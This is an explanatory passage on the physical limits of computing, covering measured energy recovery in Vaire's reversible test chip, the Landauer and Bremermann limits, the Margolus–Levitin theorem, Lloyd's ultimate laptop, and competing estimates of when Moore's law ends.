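Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself. Michael Frank said in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that it was the first chip to do so. Vaire had it made in a 22-nanometer process, much older than those used for current AI chips. Earley said in Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that her team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic to simple shift registers and adders.

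Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the results at 500 megahertz as recovery factors. A recovery factor is the power the circuit dissipates under a standard square-wave driver divided by the power it dissipates under the resonator, so a factor of F saves 1 − 1/F of the power.

| Circuit | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from simulation | 2 | 50% |
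| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 29% |

This explains why press reports give different savings. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that, according to Vaire, initial tests showed the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations. That figure matches the simulation, and the closest measured saving is for a capacitor array, which performs no computation. Science News reported a saving of about 30% from a test in August 2025, which matches the result for the adder.

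Science News describes the baseline as a regular chip doing the same computation. If it was instead the same circuit with a square-wave driver, as Quantum Zeitgeist's account implies, the test shows that the resonator works, but not that Ice River's adder beats the best conventional adder, which could use fewer transistors and switch less often.

### How far this is from the Landauer limit

A recovery factor is a ratio, so comparing the chip's energy use with the Landauer limit requires a typical switching energy. Ho and colleagues list 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules for switching a conventional gate. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts an operation on a 5-nanometer transistor at about 10^-16 joules. Even that is 35,000 times the Landauer limit, a gap of about 15 doublings. The adder's saving, a factor of 1.41, would reduce the gap by half a doubling,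 to 25,000 times the limit.

Leakage limits how much of the remaining gap adiabatic chips can close by slowing down. By the formula above, a 35,000-fold reduction needs a ramp of 70,000 times RC. If RC is one picosecond, the ramp takes 70 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to a few megahertz. At the leakage Ho and colleagues calculated for older transistors, each transistor would lose more energy in that time than a conventional switch uses. At their figure for FinFETs, it would lose about 9 × 10^-21 joules, or three times the Landauer limit.

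Frank's slides for Sandia National Laboratories gave a preliminary estimate that fully adiabatic switching could be up to nearly 400 times more efficient than conventional CMOS, assuming standard leakage. For a gate that starts at 10^-16 joules per switch, that improvement would still leave it about 90 times above the Landauer limit. So for a long time, the benefit of reversible chips would be wasting less of the CV² switching energy, and they would pass the Landauer limit much later, if at all.

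A 400-fold gain is 8.6 doublings, or 23 years at 2.7 years per doubling. If it multiplied the H100's 200-fold headroom, it would move the end date from 2044 to about 2067. But the two gains probably overlap, because leakage takes a larger share of the total energy as the switching energy shrinks.

### Progress in 2026

Earley told Clarke that Vaire's second chip would focus on the logic and aim for competitive performance, power and area. The 2026 news on Vaire's website runs to at least September but includes no measurements from a second chip. In April, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept. Vaire plans to have a commercial chip in 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples.

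The field's history is a reason to doubt that schedule. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programs that built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was the inductor. A reversible chip moves about as much energy in and out of its wires as a conventional one, and the inductor has to store and return that energy every cycle. An inductor with quality factor Q loses about 2π/Q of the stored energy per cycle, so a Q of 100 means a loss of about 6%, however efficient the logic is.

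His remedy is a superconducting inductor that stores energy in the motion of its charge carriers, which takes less space than storing it in a magnetic field. He calculates that one layer of these could supply a chip that controls quantum bits at 4 kelvin. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

Superconducting devices can already work close to the minimum energy that physics permits. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit that uses an estimated five times that minimum to flip at −269 °C. But the energy needed for cooling offsets much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

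### Two slow chips or one fast one

Running more chips at lower speed saves money only if chips are cheap compared with electricity, and they currently are not. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If a reversible chip had the same speed, power and price, replacing one chip with two at half speed would add $30,000 of hardware and save $1,500 of electricity.

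More generally, with n chips each running at 1/n of full speed, the five-year cost is

$30,000 × n + $3,000 / n.

Cost is lowest at n = √(3,000/30,000), or about 0.3, so a buyer would prefer fewer chips running faster, if the chips could tolerate the higher speed. Doubling the number of chips saves money only when a chip's lifetime electricity costs more than twice as much as the chip. The chip would have to cost less than $1,500, or electricity would have to cost more than about $2 per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 cents.

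Scarce power could reverse the result. Four chips at half speed draw the same power as one at full speed and do twice the work. A company that cannot get another 700 watts could double its output by buying three more chips for $90,000. With power available, it would buy one more fast chip for $30,000, so the slow chips make sense only if powering that fast chip for five years costs more than $60,000, which would require power to be almost unobtainable.

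Limits on cooling also favor slow chips. These chips give off less heat, so engineers can pack them more closely, which also shortens the distance data has to travel. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, pointed out to Science News that packing in more chips raises the cost. The approach would become attractive if stacking many layers of logic were cheap and heat were the only obstacle.

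Recovering energy without slowing down avoids the need to buy extra chips, but it saves little money. A chip that matched the H100's speed on half its power would save the same $1,500, or 5% of the purchase price. That leaves little to spend on extra transistors and inductors.

### Noise and local erasure

Even a perfect adiabatic circuit would have to correct errors. Reilly and Lloyd point out that error correction needs a steady supply of fresh bits, set to zero, on which the computer records what went wrong. It must then erase these records or keep storing them. The number of fresh bits needed grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however low the error rate.

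They estimate it at t × ε log(1/ε) for t steps with an error probability of ε each. For an error rate of one in 10^15, this is one bit per 20 trillion steps. For one in a thousand, it is one bit per 100 steps. Noise therefore gives reversible computing a ceiling of its own, but engineers can raise it enormously by making errors rarer. (The estimate leaves out the energy that the error-correcting gates themselves use.)

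Condon and colleagues study a different energy loss, which arises because each gate acts only on its own inputs. If two copies of a random bit are at opposite ends of a chip, erasing one loses no information overall, since the other survives. But a gate that erases one copy without access to the other must still release kT ln 2 of energy, which the computer cannot recover.

The main example is a circuit that computes the AND of n random bits and then erases its inputs and intermediate results. It uses only erasure gates and AND gates that keep their inputs. A tree of gates that combines the bits in pairs is faster than a chain that takes in one bit at a time, but the tree's unrecoverable heat grows in proportion to n, while the chain's stays below a fixed amount however long the chain gets.

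This is because erasing a predictable bit takes little energy. After a few steps, the chain's running result is almost certainly 0. The tree's first layer has half as many gates as there are inputs. Each of these gates outputs a 1 a quarter of the time, and erasing such a bit takes 0.81 times the Landauer limit. For 1,000 inputs, erasing all the intermediate results takes about 500 times the limit in the tree and about twice the limit in the chain.

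This doesn't contradict Bennett, because a tree of Toffoli gates could clear its intermediate results by running backward. But designers who want to save energy without making every step reversible may have to accept slower circuits. Condon and colleagues also construct a circuit that sorts a list with no unrecoverable heat, but only if every gate is ideal and works infinitely slowly.

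## Bremermann's limit and Lloyd's ultimate laptop

A reversible computer could in principle lose almost no energy at each step, so the Landauer limit would not cap its speed. Quantum mechanics seems to impose a different cap. A system needs energy to change quickly, even if it recovers all of that energy afterward, and a kilogram of matter holds a limited amount of energy.

### Bremermann's conjecture

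The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a cap of this kind in 1962. He supposed that a computer represents its bits by energy levels. By Einstein's formula, a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to divide among them. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, ΔE Δt ≥ h, to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt can't distinguish energies closer together than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. Each bit then needs at least h/Δt of energy, and the machine can process at most

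mc²/h = (9.0 × 10^16 J) / (6.63 × 10^-34 J s) = 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second

for one kilogram. Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10^47 per gram and called it a conjecture.

Bremermann was more interested in search problems than in the future of hardware. At his limit, a computer with the mass of the Earth would process fewer than 10^93 bits in ten billion years, while chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. He concluded that speed alone would never solve such problems and that programmers would have to find cleverer methods.

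In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000), Lloyd notes that critics had faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that a quick measurement can determine an energy precisely. The relation instead limits how soon a system can change. A quantum state with an energy spread of ΔE needs at least h/(4ΔE) seconds to turn into an orthogonal state, one that a measurement can always tell apart from the original.

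### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

The spread alone doesn't cap the speed of a machine with a given amount of energy, because a state with a low average energy can have an enormous spread. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this loophole. They proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least

t ≥ h/4E

to reach an orthogonal state.

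The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels E_n with probabilities p_n, and each level's contribution rotates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the original state is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h).

It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are orthogonal. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term, with x = 2πE_n t/h, gives

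Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which is the theorem.

An equal superposition of states with energies 0 and 2E reaches the limit, flipping between two orthogonal states 4E/h times per second. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, proved that no other kind of state reaches it, although some come arbitrarily close. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can sustain only half that rate, 2E/h. At this lower rate, Margolus and Levitin note, an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

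Lloyd uses the faster rate and counts one flip as one logical operation. Putting in all the energy of one kilogram gives

4mc²/h = 2mc²/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second,

where ħ is h/2π. This is exactly four times Bremermann's number. The slower rate would give 2.7 × 10^50, which changes an extrapolated date by only one doubling.

Parallel computing doesn't raise the maximum number of operations per second for a given energy. If a designer splits the energy E equally among N logic gates, each has E/N and can do at most 4E/(hN) operations per second. Together the N gates can do at most 4E/h, the same as a single gate with all the energy. The designer can choose between a few fast gates and many slow ones, and the best choice depends on how easily the problem splits into parts.

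### One kilogram in one liter

Lloyd's imaginary laptop also has a maximum memory, set by the maximum entropy of its contents. Storing n bits takes 2^n distinguishable states, and entropy measures the number of states available.

At full speed all the mass has become energy, so Lloyd treats the laptop as a one-liter box of radiation. With 9.0 × 10^16 joules of energy, the radiation has a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and an entropy of 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives a memory of 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This calculation includes only photons, but adding other particles would make little difference, since 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

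If the laptop uses all of this memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimeter box, long enough for a bit to flip nearly 10^10 times. Distant parts of the laptop therefore have to work almost independently.

Making the laptop smaller shortens the time signals take to cross it. The extreme case is a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 meters. It has the same energy and so the same speed, but its memory is only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes. A signal can travel around it in roughly the time a bit takes to flip, so it can work on one long chain of steps. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after about 10^32 operations, and the user would have to recover the answer from its radiation. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to know whether that is possible.

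### The obstacles Lloyd names

Single quantum gates already reach the speed limit. In the quantum computers of 2000, a bit stored in the spin of an atomic nucleus flipped as fast as the theorem allows for the energy of its interaction with the magnetic field, but that energy was a tiny fraction of the energy in the atom's mass. Conventional computers also use billions of electrons for each bit, which makes them reliable but leaves most of the matter's computing capacity unused.

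Lloyd observes that the rest of the energy can be released, since a thermonuclear explosion releases part of it. Controlling it would be harder, because his laptop would have to guide a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees through an exact series of logical steps. Designers of quantum computers, by contrast, choose low energies and temperatures so that they can control every part.

Errors also limit the laptop, because it must discard the information that records them, and it can do so only by radiating from its surface. At 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, a ten-centimeter cube can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, enough to handle one error for every 10^10 operations. Discarding each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, which at this temperature is 5.6 × 10^-15 joules, two million times the figure at room temperature. The total is 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. At that rate the laptop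 would use up its entire mass-energy in a quarter of a nanosecond, so it would need a continuous supply of new energy. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit.

Lloyd also gives a figure for a computer made of ordinary matter, which would avoid the explosion. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed about 10^15 operations per bit per second, the machine would do 10^40 operations per second. Input and output would still be slow, since reading just 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,000 years.

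Both of Lloyd's machines have to compute reversibly. Suppose a one-kilowatt computer at 300 kelvin erases one bit per step. The Landauer limit of 2.87 × 10^-21 joules then holds it to

1,000 / (2.87 × 10^-21) = 3.5 × 10^23 steps per second,

which is 27 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Even the machine made of ordinary matter would need 3 × 10^19 watts if every step erased a bit, or more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Anyone who extrapolates Moore's law to Lloyd's limit is therefore assuming that engineers will first perfect reversible computing.

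### Three end dates for Moore's law

Physicists have used such limits to estimate how long Moore's law could last, and their answers range from 75 to 600 years because they were bounding different things.

Lloyd compared his laptop with a computer from about the year 2000 that did 10^10 operations per second on 10^10 bits. He estimated that his laptop was 40 orders of magnitude faster and that closing the gap would take 250 years if the trend continued, which he considered highly unlikely. Forty orders of magnitude are 133 doublings. These would take 200 years at the 18-month doubling time given in the published paper, or 266 years at the two-year doubling time given in the preprint of February 2000, so the 250-year figure is probably based on the slower rate.

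Lloyd also wrote in the paper that two more decades of progress at the same pace would bring computers that process information at the scale of single atoms. Conventional chips had not reached that scale by 2020. Nvidia's Rubin of 2026 has 3.4 × 10^11 transistors, whereas a kilogram of matter has 10^25 atoms.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), bounded the number of bits that a civilization could ever process. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, most galaxies will eventually be out of reach. They calculated that a civilization could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, by sending out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The expansion also sets a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, below which a computer can't cool itself without using energy. Dividing the energy collected by kT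 ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

From this they concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. They state no starting point, but 10^120 is about 399 doublings from a single bit, which would take 598 years at 18 months each. If one of Lloyd's laptops from 2000 kept doubling its speed at the same rate, its total operations would reach the bound in about 510 years.

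Neither figure is a realistic deadline. Most of the energy in the calculation comes from billions of light-years away, and in 600 years the machines collecting it could travel at most 600 light-years. Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* reported at the time that people in the chip industry expected Moore's law to break down within a decade or two.

The shortest estimate comes from an interview in Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009), where Levitin said that reaching the quantum limit would take 75 to 80 years "if we believe in Moore's law". His paper with Toffoli contains no such date. According to the article, the two had calculated that a perfect quantum computer would do ten quadrillion (10^16) times as many operations per second, for each unit of energy, as the fastest processors of 2009. That is 53 doublings, which take 80 years at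 18 months each.

The gap is so much smaller than Lloyd's that they can't have counted the energy in the processor's mass. For a processor that does 10^11 operations per second, a gap of 10^16 implies an energy of about 2 × 10^-7 joules. A 100-watt chip uses that much in two nanoseconds, so they were probably counting only the energy the circuits were using at a given moment.

| | Lloyd, 2000 | Krauss and Starkman, 2004 | Levitin and Toffoli, 2009 |
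|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Operations per second of one kilogram | All bits a civilization ever processes | Operations per second per unit of energy |
| Starting point | 10^10 per second | Not stated; one bit fits | Fastest processors of 2009 |
| Ceiling | 5.4 × 10^50 per second | 1.35 × 10^120 bits | 10^16 times the start |
| Doublings | About 133 | 399 | 53 |
| Implied years per doubling | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
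| Years until the end | 250 | 600 | 75 to 80 |
| Years at 2 per doubling | 266 | 798 | 106 |

The choice of doubling time explains little of the disagreement. Even with the same doubling time, the answers in the last row differ by a factor of more than seven.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, told Physics Today that 75 years was extremely optimistic and that Moore's law would probably last no more than 20. He still thought it beautiful that an absolute limit exists, and suggested that if a theory of physics allowed infinitely fast computing, something might be wrong with the theory.

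Lloyd's calculation gives a similar answer if it starts from today's hardware. Rubin does 4 × 10^15 FP16 operations per second. If we assume it has a mass of one kilogram, it is 117 doublings from the ultimate laptop. Those doublings would take about 270 years at 2.3 years each, the rate Epoch AI finds for the speed of single chips. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 81 doublings away, or 186 years. An FP16 multiplication involves a thousand or more logic gates, so counting each gate as an operation would remove about ten doublings from both figures.

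### How much a loose limit is worth

Writers on AI sometimes treat these bounds as firm constraints on future machines. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), for example, repeats a passage that cites Bremermann, Lloyd and others for limits that no future hardware will overcome. Even if that is true, a limit can be too far beyond current hardware to affect what engineers build.

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reviews dozens of limits and assesses how tight they are, meaning how closely real technology can approach them. He finds several fundamental limits "substantially loose". The Landauer limit was one of these in practice, and real machines are even further from Bremermann's limit, which Markov lists beside it.

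Some limits also depend on an assumption that engineers can drop. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the standard formula for diffraction implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers can't produce features smaller than about 69 nanometers. Manufacturers still used this light for the 45-nanometer and later the 14-nanometer generations of chips. The formula describes diffraction correctly, but it assumes that the stencil looks like the intended pattern. Engineers distorted the stencil so that the blurred image had the right shape.

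Forecasts based on engineering trends can also be too optimistic. The industry's roadmap once predicted that processors would run at 10 gigahertz in the 45-nanometer generation, but actual ones ran at 3 to 4. Markov suggests that when a new technology keeps running into difficulties, the cause may be a limit nobody has identified yet. The limit that eventually stops progress may therefore not be among those already known.

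### Jordan's counterexample

A more direct objection is that the theorem doesn't limit computing speed at all. Lloyd's calculation, like Levitin and Toffoli's, assumes that each operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) accepts the theorem but describes a quantum computer that violates this assumption.

In Jordan's design, the steps of a calculation lie along a line, and a clock made of quantum bits keeps track of the position. The clock is a wave spread over about G steps, where G is the number of gates in the calculation, whereas an ordinary clock would be at one step at a time. At each position, the wave is linked to the data as they stand after that many gates. Jordan adds blank steps at both ends so that the wave starts before the first gate and finishes beyond the last.

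After the wave moves forward one step, it still overlaps almost entirely with its previous position, so the new state is far from orthogonal to the old one. The wave reaches an orthogonal state only after moving by its whole width, which takes about G steps. The computer therefore goes through roughly three orthogonal states during the entire calculation, however many gates it has. A wider wave also has less energy, so the number of gates per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to G, without limit. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are linked, so the gates still act in the right order.

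This doesn't make unlimited speed possible, and Jordan thinks physics is unlikely to allow it. If the forces between qubits have a fixed strength, his best design keeps a constant speed while its energy shrinks. To go ever faster on a fixed amount of energy, it needs forces that grow with the length of the calculation. He leaves open whether another design could avoid that, and whether any such computer could withstand noise. The basic version also needs a clock qubit for every gate, so the 10^31 bits that fit in Lloyd's liter would limit one run to 10^31 gates. Jordan can shorten the clock, but only by making more qubits interact at once.

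The theorem still holds, and so does Lloyd's speed limit for any machine that reaches an orthogonal state at every step, as classical digital computers do. His memory limit is unaffected because it comes from entropy. For other machines, Jordan suggests deriving a speed limit from how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. If the qubits are atoms 0.3 nanometers apart and signals travel at the speed of light, a gate acting on two neighbors takes at least 10^-18 seconds. A kilogram of 10^25 atoms could then do at most about 10^43 operations per second, however little energy each operation needed. That is a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, but at 2.3 years per doubling, Moore's law would take only 23 years longer to reach it.
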